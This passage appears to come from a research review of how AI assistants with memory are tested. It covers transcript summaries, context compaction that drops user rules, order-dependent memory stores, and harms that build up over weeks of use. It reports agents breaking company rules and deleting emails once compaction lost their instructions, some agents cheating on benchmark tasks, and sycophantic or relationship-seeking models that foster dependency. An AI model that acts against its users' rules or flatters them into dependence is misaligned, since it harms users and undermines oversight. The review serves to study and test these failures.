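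The synthetic contexts contained nothing about the user, but they still raised over-agreeable replies by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. For GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the real transcripts had a similar effect. Part of a transcript's effect on replies may therefore not depend on who the user is, and even an accurate summary of the user would lose that part.

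Llama's results need particular caution. Some contexts made the model produce nonsense, so the researchers excluded 38% of the real transcripts and 55% of the synthetic ones. They also suggest that Llama may be bad at writing profiles. GPT 4.1 Mini took part in all the original conversations, so the other four models were answering from conversations they had not had. Cheng and colleagues found that this can change the ranking of memory designs.

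In another part of the study, participants rated how closely explanations of ten US political topics matched their own views. For each topic they saw one explanation written with their transcript and one written without it. The transcript made no significant difference on average, but participants rated the two explanations differently in 48% of cases. Chance probably accounts for some of this, because a model that explains election policy twice may propose voter identification once and paper ballots the next time. The study did not measure how often two explanations written without a transcript would get different ratings. But the transcript brought explanations closer to participants' views when the model could infer those views accurately. The average over all users did not show this, so a tester who compares a summary with a transcript should compare the replies user by user.

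### Do the results hold for other models?

All five models date from 2025. The closest thing to a replication is *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which measured how often 14 models agreed with users when they should not have. Adding a user profile, with no prior conversation, raised the rate in all 14 models, by 0.3 to 21 percentage points. Using a conversation that suited the user's persona instead of one about science and technology changed the rate by −0.4 to +10.5 points, and raised it in 13 of the 14. Some models reacted mostly to the profile, others mostly to the conversation, and some hardly at all. Two models can therefore have the same failure rate for different reasons, and a profile would substitute well for the transcript in one but poorly in the other.

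The two studies disagree on one point. When *From Preference Data to Personalization* added 32,000 tokens of analytical conversation with no personal content, the rate fell by 1.45 points on average, whereas the synthetic contexts in the earlier study raised it for three models. Some models may have reacted differently from the average, and the two studies used different tasks. The later study also tested only one length.

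*OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that personalise too much, reports that replies with memory contained more agreement, intensifiers and softening phrases than replies without it, across users with quite different backgrounds. The prompt for replies with memory also told the model to act as the user's friend and to work in the user's personality where relevant. As with Jain and colleagues' profiles, these instructions may have caused part of the increase.

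An assistant's behavior also depends on which memory writer makes the summary. In Xu and colleagues' tests of unwanted personal references, replacing the full history with MemU's memories more than doubled GPT-5.4-mini's score, while A-Mem's memories lowered it slightly.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

ChatGPT itself condenses earlier conversations into safety summaries, which are meant to carry forward context that could change the meaning of a later request. For example, a request that looks harmless alone can mean something else after an earlier conversation about suicide. According to OpenAI, a model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time, and they currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long to take it into account.

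OpenAI scored the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, with averages of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. An average of 4.34 could mean that nearly all the summaries had small flaws or, if the lowest possible score is 1, that 16.5% got the lowest score and the rest were perfect. The difference matters because a false note can affect later conversations. For example, a novelist's questions about poisons might become a note that the user has been asking how to poison someone.

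Neither score measures what the summaries leave out. A note could be entirely relevant and true and still omit the one remark that made a later request dangerous. Testers need the summary to be sufficient, so their main question is whether it omits anything that matters.

OpenAI also reports how much more often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in difficult test conversations after a set of updates.

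| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

Only the second row directly concerns the summaries, which carry information between conversations. Its updates also included training the model to use the extra context, so the gain can't be credited to the summaries alone.

The figures also lack baselines. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, or from 40% to 90% if OpenAI meant percentage points. The starting rate was at most two thirds, since otherwise the new rate would exceed 100%. So at least a third of responses in the suicide and self-harm conversations fell short before the updates, but the share that still does could be close to zero or well over half. OpenAI chose these cases to be hard, so the rates would not apply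 to ordinary chats. In ordinary chats, it reports that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

OpenAI's account does not compare results from the notes with results from the full transcripts. Running the same probes with the transcripts in place of the notes would be enough to show how much protection is lost by shortening them.

### Compaction and lost instructions

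Compaction can replace a transcript with a summary in the middle of a session, often without the user noticing. Most research on compaction concerns agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, because their sessions quickly fill the input limit. The tests check whether an agent still follows the rules it followed before compaction.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule early in a session, such as never to email anyone outside the company. After some routine work, the agent received a request it could fulfil only by breaking the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program, rather than a model, checked whether the agent's action had the forbidden effect. Chen ran each model three times on each of nine rules, so each figure below is based on 27 runs.

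| Model | No rule given | Rule in the full context | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

No agent broke a rule that was still in its context, but after one compaction 30% of runs ended in a violation. DeepSeek's rate was higher than with no rule at all, and Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending task look normal. That gap is only six runs out of 27, though, so it could be chance.

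The assistant broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary kept it, and in 38% of the 315 runs where the summary omitted it. These counts include runs in which Chen added text that made the summary more likely to omit the rule. In a cleaner test with GLM-5.1, 60% of runs violated the rule when the summary omitted it, and none did when the rule was put back into the same summary.

Compaction mainly increased violations of local rules, which an organisation sets for itself and a model has no other reason to follow. Violations rose by an average of 50 points across the five local rules, with rises of 67 points for a rule to write emails only in English, 62 for the ban on outside email and 43 for a spending limit. They rose by 6 points across four general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, because the models mostly refuse requests to break these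 norms even without instructions to do so.

Much of what a user tells a chat assistant affects its behavior only while that information is in its context. Suppose someone recovering from alcoholism asks for recipes and says at the start that none should contain wine. Nothing in the model's training makes it avoid wine in a stew, so if a summary drops the remark, the assistant is likely to suggest recipes with wine. A tester who checks the summary only with requests that any model would refuse won't notice that the remark is missing.

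Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, with 15 runs for each combination. When GLM-5.1 wrote the summary, violations stayed between 7% and 13% whichever of three models acted on it. When DeepSeek wrote it, they ranged from 33% with Claude acting to 93% with DeepSeek acting. Chen concludes that the summariser causes the failures, not the agent. That goes a little too far, because the violation rate also depended on which model acted on the same DeepSeek summaries, so a test result applies to the pair of models.

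When Chen cut the length limit for summaries from 300 words to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Few products would summarise a long session in 15 words, so the results near 300 words are the realistic ones. Repeated compaction did more damage, with violations reaching 78% after four rounds.

### How often do rules survive?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a different task in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but when asked to continue afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of them. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction to wait. Based on the researchers' counts, the agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was lost (37%) and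 in 2 of the 25 where it was kept (8%).

The researchers then placed instructions of 15 kinds in contexts of about 100,000 tokens. The compaction methods they tested kept 17% of the instructions on average. Instructions survived more often if the user had repeated them, stressed their importance or, in most settings, given them late in the conversation. With contexts of 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90% in one setting. Ordinary chat was the hardest setting, but the researchers built those contexts by joining an average of 128 separate conversations, so a summariser may have dropped an instruction because it assumed the instruction no longer applied once its conversation ended.

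Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found milder losses with real users. In 44 sessions between people and a coding agent, 81% of the 269 instructions that users gave before a compaction survived the next summary. Summaries lost 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. If instructions about what to leave alone faced the same risk at every compaction, about a quarter would survive three.

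The two studies' figures differ partly because Wang and colleagues inserted rules that had little to do with the surrounding task, while the real users' instructions were mostly about the task itself. Neither figure is a general rate at which instructions survive summarising, but both suggest that summarisers keep what the agent needs to continue and drop the limits on how it should do so.

Salle and colleagues also show why ordinary performance tests miss the problem. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models on tasks that take hours. For those two models, changing how early compaction started did not measurably change task scores. But in one benchmark, where agents had to rebuild a program without copying it or using the internet, the first summary dropped on average about one of the three rules, and the tenth about two, even though the summary instructions asked for the user's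 constraints. The choice of model again mattered a great deal, with Claude Opus 4.6 losing 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex losing 2.7.

A lost rule does not always lead to harm. In Salle and colleagues' tests, the agents that cheated began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why they started. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, found that rules stored in a protected part of the context survived, while rules stored with the ordinary history were sometimes dropped or weakened. But in a separate test of behaviour, the model proposed no unsafe action in 90 attempts, and Santos-Grueiro concludes that a missing rule alone does not establish unsafe behaviour. Losing a rule changes little when the model would rarely do the forbidden thing anyway, but models often fulfilled Chen's requests when no rule existed, so losing the rule had an immediate effect.

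Testers who inspect summaries should also look for altered rules, not just missing ones. Santos-Grueiro describes rules that remain in a weaker form and rules that now apply to the wrong object. For example, a summary might turn "never suggest wine" into "prefers recipes without wine", which would pass a simple check for the word "wine".

### Prohibitions in long conversations

These comparisons treat the full transcript as the standard, but a model can also stop following a rule that is still in its context. In Chen's test of this, GLM-5.1 obeyed every rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, which is short by current standards.

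In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested 12 models at six conversation lengths, in 4,416 trials. As conversations went on, the models followed prohibitions less often but kept following instructions to do something. With Mistral Large 3, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with positive instructions stayed at 100%. Gamage's explanation is that a model that obeys a positive instruction, such as to end each reply with a source, fills the conversation with examples to copy, while obeying a prohibition leaves none. Padding had much less effect than the same length of relevant text, so length alone did not produce the decline.

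This could make an assistant look safer in a test that uses summaries than it is in the product. Suppose the product gives the assistant full transcripts, but the tester replaces a 16-turn conversation with a short summary that includes the prohibition. The rule is now close to the probe and surrounded by little other text, so the model may obey it more often than it would for a real user. Gamage found that repeating a prohibition before compliance had fallen too far restored compliance, and the summary does roughly the same thing. A summary that omits a rule makes the test's failure rate too high, while one that keeps the rule in a much shorter text can make the rate too low. These errors might cancel on average but still be large for particular users.

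### Keeping rules outside the summary

Developers can reduce the damage by storing rules separately. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message, copy any instructions into a list and attach the list to the compacted context. The list contained more than 90% of the instructions, and the assistant's compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%, on a two-answer test where guessing would score about 50%. Chen's version restored the rules' original wording after every compaction, which eliminated the violations and used about 47 tokens. Agents with the restored rules also completed 99% of permitted requests, so they had not just become more cautious.

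A separate list also helps testers, because they can check it item by item and vary it without rewriting the rest of the summary. They still need to send probes. In the email experiment, repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that earlier work offers no formal guarantee of what compaction preserves. Its own mathematical models cover only a single compaction, while a long session can involve dozens.

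*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) proposes sorting stored information by how much loss is acceptable. Rules that limit the agent's behaviour must be kept in full, preferences can be merged, and records of past events can be dropped. That may suit a coding agent, for which yesterday's edits matter less once the files are saved, but it suits a personal assistant less well. A user's remark that they have started on a blood thinner is a record of a past event, and so is a mention of an overdose last month. Because neither is an instruction, a summary could drop both and still pass every test of whether the assistant follows what it was told.

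## When does the order of events change the result?

What an assistant remembers can depend on when a user said something as well as on what she said. For example, it might remember that she takes a blood thinner if she mentioned it in her latest session but forget it if she mentioned it in her first. Ignoring order would spare testers most of the possible histories, but this is sound only if the assistant treats the reordered histories the same way.

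### Events that commute

Two events *commute* if the assistant ends up in the same state whichever comes first. In arithmetic, adding two to a number commutes with adding three to it, but not with doubling it.

The same idea applies to a memory store that grows step by step. *Chow-Liu Ordering for Long-Context Reasoning in Chain-of-Agents* (2026) describes a system that reads a long text in pieces and rewrites a size-limited summary after each piece. If M is the current memory and x the next piece, the new memory is F(M, x), where F is the updating step that a language model carries out. For an assistant, x would be a session. Two sessions x and y commute in the state M if

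F(F(M, x), y) = F(F(M, y), x).

A memory writer can produce different text on different runs, so the equation requires both orders to produce each possible store with the same probability. If every pair of sessions commutes in every state, the order of the whole history makes no difference, because repeatedly swapping neighbouring sessions can turn any order into any other.

A store can meet the update condition even if swapping two sessions almost always changes the result. The order of sessions affects the store as the memory writer builds it, and the finished store already reflects that effect. Order is therefore not a reason to avoid probing a snapshot of a real user's store. It is a problem when testers describe a history by listing its sessions without their order, or when they build all their stores by replaying sessions in one order.

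### Why sessions may not commute

The simplest cause is overwriting. If each new value in a profile field replaces the old one, the field keeps only the last value written. In Spencer's tests, a passing cold overwrote a permanent allergy. If the user had mentioned the cold first, the allergy would have stayed.

A recency limit can make the order of events matter later. Suppose a store keeps the three latest sessions. It holds the same sessions after A, B, C as after B, A, C, but when session D arrives, it drops A in the first case and B in the second. A tester who records only which sessions are in the store may predict the next reply correctly but get the following one wrong.

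Many memory writers also merge similar records. Suppose a writer compares each new record with the first record in every existing group. A record about walking resembles one about hiking, and the hiking record resembles one about camping, but the walking and camping records have little in common. If the walking record arrives first and the hiking record second, the camping record starts its own group. If the hiking record arrives first, all three join one group, and the writer may keep only one of them.

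The effect of a deletion request depends on when the user makes it. "Forget my medical details" removes what the user has already said, not what she says next week. When the memory writer runs in the background, deleting a chat before the run may leave nothing to save, but after the run, details from the chat may already be in memory.

Two stores with the same entries can still produce different replies if the product puts those entries into the context in different orders.

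### A health fact and its correction

Suppose a user says in March that she has no drug allergies. In June, after a bad reaction, she says she is allergic to penicillin. In September, she asks whether she can take leftover amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The assistant needs the June statement to answer safely.

The memory writer would normally process the March chat before the June chat. But the order could reverse if the product imports old chats, works through a backlog, or processes the March chat again because the user reopened it in August. The store's contents then depend on its design.

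| How the store keeps the information | March processed first | June processed first |
|---|---|---|
| One field, where the latest arrival replaces the old value | Allergic to penicillin | No allergies |
| One field, where the latest date replaces the old value | Allergic to penicillin | Allergic to penicillin |
| A list of all statements, sorted by date | Both, with June last | Both, with June last |
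| A list of all statements, undated and in order of arrival | Both, with June last | Both, with March last |

The order of the two sessions doesn't change the result in the designs that use dates. In the undated list, the model has to choose between contradictory entries, and it may use whichever comes last.

Suppose the assistant fails on 2% of questions about amoxicillin when the store contains only the allergy, and on 40% when it contains only "no allergies". A tester who uses the first design and replays every history in date order will report 2%. If the product processes sessions in reverse order for one user in 20, the true failure rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%, nearly twice the reported rate.

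A good state summary has to reflect the order in which events happened. If the user had reported the allergy in March and a specialist had ruled it out in June, "no allergies" would be the right entry in September. But the order in which the memory writer processes the records should have no effect. A tester who shuffles sessions without keeping their dates can't tell the order of events from the order of processing.

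A correction can also fail when it has not yet reached the store. In one case that Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe, an email thread contained a request for the assistant to confirm an address, along with a corrected ZIP code, but the assistant used the old code from its memory.

### The same records in opposite orders

*RoutePrism* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of processing order alone by building memory twice from the same records, once in their listed order and once in reverse. The dates and wording of the records, the questions and the answering model stayed the same. The records came from PersonaMem, a benchmark of simulated conversations with four to seven records per user and four possible answers to each question. In two readings, a language model selected 63 questions, from 29 users, whose correct answers did not depend on the order of the records.

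The main memory policy was a *compactor*, which grouped records that shared at least 5.5% of their distinct words and kept only the latest arrival in each group. Another policy, Recent-3, kept the three latest arrivals. Source overlap, the number of records that reached the model in both runs divided by the number that reached it in either run, was 0.057 for the compactor and 0.166 for Recent-3. An overlap of 1 would mean that the model received the same records in both runs.

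Much of this happens because the policies keep so few records. If a user has five records, Recent-3 keeps the last three when they are read in order and the first three when the order is reversed. The two runs share one record out of five, an overlap of 0.2. With four records the overlap is 0.5, and with six or seven it is zero. The compactor kept about 1.7 records on average, so reversing the order usually replaced all of them.

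Xu and colleagues asked each question several times, because a model can give different answers to the same input. Answers from the two orders of events disagreed more often than repeated answers from the same order, by 53 percentage points for the compactor and 49 for Recent-3.

Average accuracy for Recent-3 changed by only about 3 points, with a margin of error that included zero, because the questions that improved offset those that got worse. Reversing the order raised the compactor's accuracy by 44 points. The useful records tended to come early in this benchmark, so reversing the order put them last, and the compactor kept the latest records.

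### Restoring one record

The researchers then tested whether the lost records caused the wrong answers. They took questions for which reordering had removed exactly one record that directly supported the correct answer. There were 33 such questions for the compactor and 36 for Recent-3. They either put that record back or added a different record that did not support the answer, keeping the number of records and the prompt length equal.

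| What the model received | Accuracy, compactor | Accuracy, Recent-3 |
|---|---|---|
| The supporting record, kept by one order | 87.5% | 94.0% |
| No supporting record, because the other order lost it | 21.0% | 26.9% |
| The supporting record, restored | 88.1% | 91.7% |
| An unrelated record in its place | 28.0% | 16.7% |

Restoring the supporting record raised accuracy by 67 points for the compactor and 65 for Recent-3, while the unrelated record helped little or not at all. Without the supporting record, the model did about as well as guessing among four answers. The result held for the four proprietary models tested. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, the gain with the compactor was 21 points and could have been chance.

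These gains show how much losing the one record that matters worsens the result. They don't measure the average effect of reordering a history, because the cases were selected because a reordering had lost that record.

Xu and colleagues also traced the problem to how the compactor chooses which record to keep from each group. When only this choice depended on arrival order, reversing the records changed which ones survived for all 63 questions. When only the grouping depended on arrival order, reordering the records changed the survivors for at most 4 questions. Of all possible orders of each user's records, about 80% left different survivors than the listed order did.

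Using the benchmark's fixed listing order for both steps removed the dependence on arrival order and made the compactor easier to test, but it consistently discarded records needed to answer the questions. The fixed rule kept a supporting record for about 12% of questions, while the arrival-based rule kept one for about 32%, averaged over all orders.

Similar effects appeared in 470 questions from another benchmark, with histories of 38 to 62 sessions. A policy that kept only the 8 or 16 latest arrivals kept none of the same sessions when the order was reversed. With the limit of 8 and a search step, accuracy was 20.6% in the original order and 8.1% in reverse. Accuracy fell most, by 39 points, on questions about facts that had changed, because their answers were usually in the most recent sessions. Even in the original order, the assistant got about four in five questions wrong, so forgetting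 reduced accuracy more than reordering did.

Two other memory designs were far less sensitive. With a simplified version of MemoChat, which summarises conversations by topic, the order of events changed the text the model received for all 63 questions, but disagreement beyond chance was only about 6 points. Changing the display order of the stored blocks without changing their text added about 1 point, which could be chance. With A-MEM, the order of events changed the tags and descriptions attached to notes, but the model received the same text. Comparing whole stores would therefore reveal a difference in A-MEM that had no effect on the replies in this test.

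All of these results concern recall, and no question tests whether an answer could harm anyone. Xu and colleagues describe the compactor as a controlled policy for isolating one fault, and they did not test commercial products.

### Shuffling the history of an office assistant

Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured safety failures in office assistants by asking them the same 40 questions with frozen memory stores of increasing size. The failure rate rose as the store grew. To find out whether the content or its order was responsible, they kept the questions and the number of stored interactions the same and changed the order in two ways. One version shuffled blocks of 50 interactions but kept the order within each block. The other shuffled every interaction individually.

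Shuffling the blocks left the upward trend in failures largely intact. After the full shuffle, failures still rose for several designs, and the design that keeps only recent interactions still had a comparatively low failure rate. The researchers conclude that accumulated content is the main cause of the rise and that order has a secondary effect that varies by design.

MemTree was the exception. Its failure rate dropped substantially when the researchers shuffled all the interactions, probably because earlier entries affect where later ones go in its tree. Testing it only with memory built from shuffled interactions would have made it look safer than it was.

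### Why the two results are compatible

Both studies changed the order of a fixed set of records, but one found large effects and the other found mostly small ones. One reason is that their memory designs keep different amounts of text. A design that saves every interaction and searches by meaning holds the same text whatever the order, so another patient's records can still cause a leak. The compactor discards most of what it receives, and what remains depends on the order in which the records arrive.

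The two studies also count different things. The failure rate of an office assistant is an average over 40 questions. If 12 questions fail in one order and a different 12 fail in another, the rate is 0.3 both times. Similarly, Recent-3 gave very different answers when the order changed, but its accuracy was almost the same.

The safety study's measure also leaves out most harm from forgetting, so if reordering deleted the record of a user's penicillin allergy, the resulting bad advice would probably not count. The shuffling experiment is good evidence that order matters little for leaks between people in most of these designs, but weak evidence about harm from forgetting. RoutePrism's recall results suggest that forgetting could depend heavily on order, but neither study directly tested whether reordering causes harm this way.

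### Repeated changes within one conversation

Order matters within a session too, because the model has to work out the current situation from everything the user has said. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested this in *Computation, Not Memory* with a task in which a model moves files between folders. The model must never touch locked files. After some commands, a message announces that one file's lock has changed, without giving the new setting. The full history stays in the prompt, so the model can always work out which files are locked.

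Two commands that toggle the same file's lock give the same result in either order, because they cancel out. Order matters when one command toggles the lock and the other sets it. An unlocked file ends up unlocked if it is locked and then toggled, but locked if it is toggled and then locked.

The researchers tested two small open models both with and without writing out their reasoning before each command. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% with reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4% to 4.8% with it.

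A model's notes from earlier in the session could make mistakes more likely. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked before a later message announced a change. Without reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of these cases when its notes stayed in the prompt, and in 10 when the researchers removed them. It also tended to give the outdated answer when asked directly whether a file was locked. The score for these answers was how often the model rated a locked file as more likely to be locked than an unlocked one, so guessing would score 0.5. Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 when nothing had changed since the last explicit statement, and 0.28 after an odd number of changes.

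Reasoning helped, but Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, that file's lock had changed earlier in the session. When the researchers labelled each announcement with its position in the sequence, its unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13 in a fresh run. The labels made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B.

The rates come from two models from one developer, tested in a very small environment, so they may not apply to commercial assistants. But users often describe changes in a similar way. Someone might say that her doctor has put her back on the old dose, then say it again after another change a month later. To know which dose she takes now, the assistant has to combine the messages in the right order.

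Adding the correct current state to the prompt may not avoid the problem. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave the models an accurate table of every lock, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 32% of its attempts instead of 49%, and Qwen3.5-9B in 16% instead of 40%. However, the models also attempted more moves, so the total number of violations did not fall. When the models used their own reasoning instead of the table, they broke the rule in 6% and 4% of attempts, respectively. An assistant that receives the right facts may therefore behave differently from one that has worked them out.

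### Testing one order from each group

Ten different events can occur in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders. Software engineers have the same problem when they check programs whose parts run at the same time. One solution is *partial-order reduction*, which puts two orders in the same group if swapping neighbouring events whose order doesn't affect the result can turn one into the other. Engineers then need to check only one order from each group.

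Suppose only three of the ten events interact. The user mentions a medicine, asks the assistant to forget it, and mentions it again with a new dose. The other seven events are chats about recipes and holidays that commute with everything, so swapping neighbours can move them to the end of any order without changing the final state. Only the order of the three matters. The 3,628,800 possible orders therefore fall into six groups of 604,800, and one test per group is enough. If the first and third events also commuted with each other, there would be only four groups.

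For an assistant, though, two orders can end in the same state and still differ in whether the replies along the way are safe. Suppose a user mentions her blood thinner in one session and asks about painkillers in another, and the memory writer saves nothing from the painkiller session. The final store is the same in either order, but the reply about painkillers may be safe only if the blood thinner session came first. The tester can put two orders in the same group only if neither session changes the chance of failure in the other.

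The method also saves little with some memory designs. Under a strict recency limit, even a chat about a holiday takes up a place and pushes something else out, so no session commutes with everything. If the design doesn't guarantee that two events commute, the tester can build the store in both orders and compare the results. Ten events make 45 pairs, which require 90 builds before any repeats. Two sessions that commute in an empty store might not commute in a full one, so the tester has to compare the orders from several starting states.

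### Covering every order of three events

If the tester doesn't know which events interact but expects any failure to involve only a few of them, they can instead use a *sequence covering array*, introduced by Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012) in *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing*. This is a set of tests, each of which runs all the events once in some order. For any three events, every possible order of those three appears in at least one test, though other events may come between them.

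Suppose the tester has four events: (a) the user mentions a blood thinner, (b) she asks the assistant to forget her medical details, (c) she says her doctor has changed her medicine, and (d) she imports a profile from another assistant. These events can occur in 24 orders, but the following six tests from the 2012 paper cover every order of any three events.

| Test | Order of the four events | Order of a, b and c within it |
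|---|---|---|
| 1 | adbc | abc |
| 2 | bacd | bac |
| 3 | bdca | bca |
| 4 | cabd | cab |
| 5 | cdba | cba |
| 6 | dacb | acb |

The last column contains all six possible orders of a, b and c, and of any other three events. No smaller set of tests could do this, because each test can show only one of the six orders.

The number of tests grows very slowly with the number of events, as Kuhn and colleagues' figures show.

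| Events | Possible orders | Tests covering any three events | Tests covering any four events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 14 | 72 |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10³² | 26 | 166 |
| 80 | 7.2 × 10¹¹⁸ | 42 | 264 |

Running the events once forward and once in reverse is enough to test both orders of every pair. RoutePrism's main comparison uses this design, so it can miss problems that need a particular order of three events. Such problems occur in other systems. When Kuhn and colleagues tested a critical system with several devices connected to a laptop, some errors could not be explained by the order of any two events.

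The method suits assistants only partly. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences*, a guide from the US standards agency, justifies it with reviews of failure reports, in which the critical condition was generally that one event had happened before another, whether or not the two were adjacent. For an assistant with a recency limit, the distance between events also matters. The assistant may retain a remark about a blood thinner after two later sessions but not after ten, and an array doesn't control how many sessions come between the remark and the probe. The tester could treat a long run of unrelated chats as a separate event, or repeat the tests with different amounts of material in between.

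Some orders are also impossible. In the laptop tests, nobody could run a scan before opening the application, so the researchers rearranged the tests that called for that order. A user can't correct a statement before making it, but a memory writer working through a backlog might process the correction first. Testing that case requires changing the processing order while keeping the original dates.

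Each order also needs several runs because results vary by chance, but the total stays manageable. Building the store ten times for each of the 14 orders and sending 50 probes to each store requires 7,000 replies, compared with about 1.8 billion for all 3,628,800 orders.

The basic arrays include each event only once, so they would not test a dose that changes three times. Qwen3-8B still got repeated changes wrong even with reasoning. A tester can list each change as a separate event, but the events then need different wording or dates so that the assistant and the person checking its replies can tell them apart.

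## What if the harm lies in the whole course of use?

Suppose a user who worries about her health asks an assistant every evening whether her headache could be a brain tumour. Each time, the assistant replies that a tumour is very unlikely and lists the symptoms that would call for a doctor. A tester who reads only one of these replies will pass it. But after 60 evenings the user may be unable to sleep until she has asked. Therapists who treat health anxiety usually discourage repeated reassurance, because the relief is short and the need for reassurance grows.

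*Path-dependent harm* comes from the course of many exchanges, so a tester can't find it in any single reply or stored state. Examples include growing dependence on an assistant and gradual escalation, in which each request goes slightly further than the last until the assistant gives help it would have refused on the first day.

Even a perfect state summary would miss the harm to the user with the headaches. If the assistant never fails in any single session, the induction proof correctly gives a failure probability of zero for the sixtieth evening, because the requirement covers only single sessions. The assistant's state may not even include the number of evenings. If the memory writer saved "worries about headaches" on the third evening and has added nothing since, the histories before the fourth and sixtieth evenings are equivalent, and the assistant will answer the same way on both,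 although the user has changed.

### The user changes too

Suppose two users with identical stored profiles both ask whether it is all right to skip a friend's party because they are tired, and the assistant tells each of them that rest matters. One sees friends every week. The other has turned down six invitations in a row and spends those evenings talking to the assistant. The reply is harmless to the first user but may harm the second. The two will probably also ask different things the next day, so the condition on the user's next message fails as well. The user's own situation is a second state, separate from the memory store, and the store may contain no trace of it.

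Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, observed users' state changing while the assistant's stayed fixed. They randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to discuss personal matters every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to use no AI. The AI kept nothing from one conversation to the next, but participants with the sycophantic and neutral versions felt slightly more understood as the weeks passed. Since the AI started every conversation from the same state, a snapshot test would have had only one state to probe, and the change must have come from the participants, who may have grown attached or just become better at explaining themselves.

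In the researchers' main comparison, the sycophantic version also lowered users' satisfaction with their real-world social contact. They rated it 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version, although the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

Memory seems to matter less than the number of sessions. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's model had no personal information, another's received summaries of earlier sessions, and a third's received a profile based on a survey. How close participants felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. Because everyone used a chatbot, the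 study can't separate the effect of five days of chatting from the effect of answering the same survey questions five times.

### What trials have found over weeks

The most detailed trial of these changes is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it either seek a relationship with the user, for instance by simulating emotion, or be cold and formal.

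In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, participants grew sadder when conversations ended. This separation distress, as the researchers call it, rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with versions that sought a relationship more strongly. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The relationship-seeking versions did not measurably improve emotional or social health compared with the formal ones.

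Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they treat as an early signal of dependency. They found it in 23% of participants. This doesn't mean 23% were dependent, because the pattern only requires one set of ratings to rise and another to fall over a month, which will happen to some people by chance. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who used a relationship-seeking version than among those who used a formal one. The researchers tested only for an increase, which makes statistical significance easier to reach. Giving the model access to earlier chats mostly had no effect, although participants clearly noticed it.

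In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or, in the control group, for one day. A browser extension blocked the services. The two-week group became less lonely than the control group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met people in person more often. In a survey two weeks after the ban ended, which 442 people answered, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. These effects are small. With a difference of 0.10, a random member of the two-week group would be less lonely than a random member of the control group about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

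About 84% of these people had used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and topics such as relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations collected. In open-ended answers about their social lives, 7.7% of responses from the two-week group described turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. An assistant could therefore add to someone's loneliness by giving her an excellent recipe if she would otherwise have phoned her mother for it, and testing the recipe would not reveal that harm.

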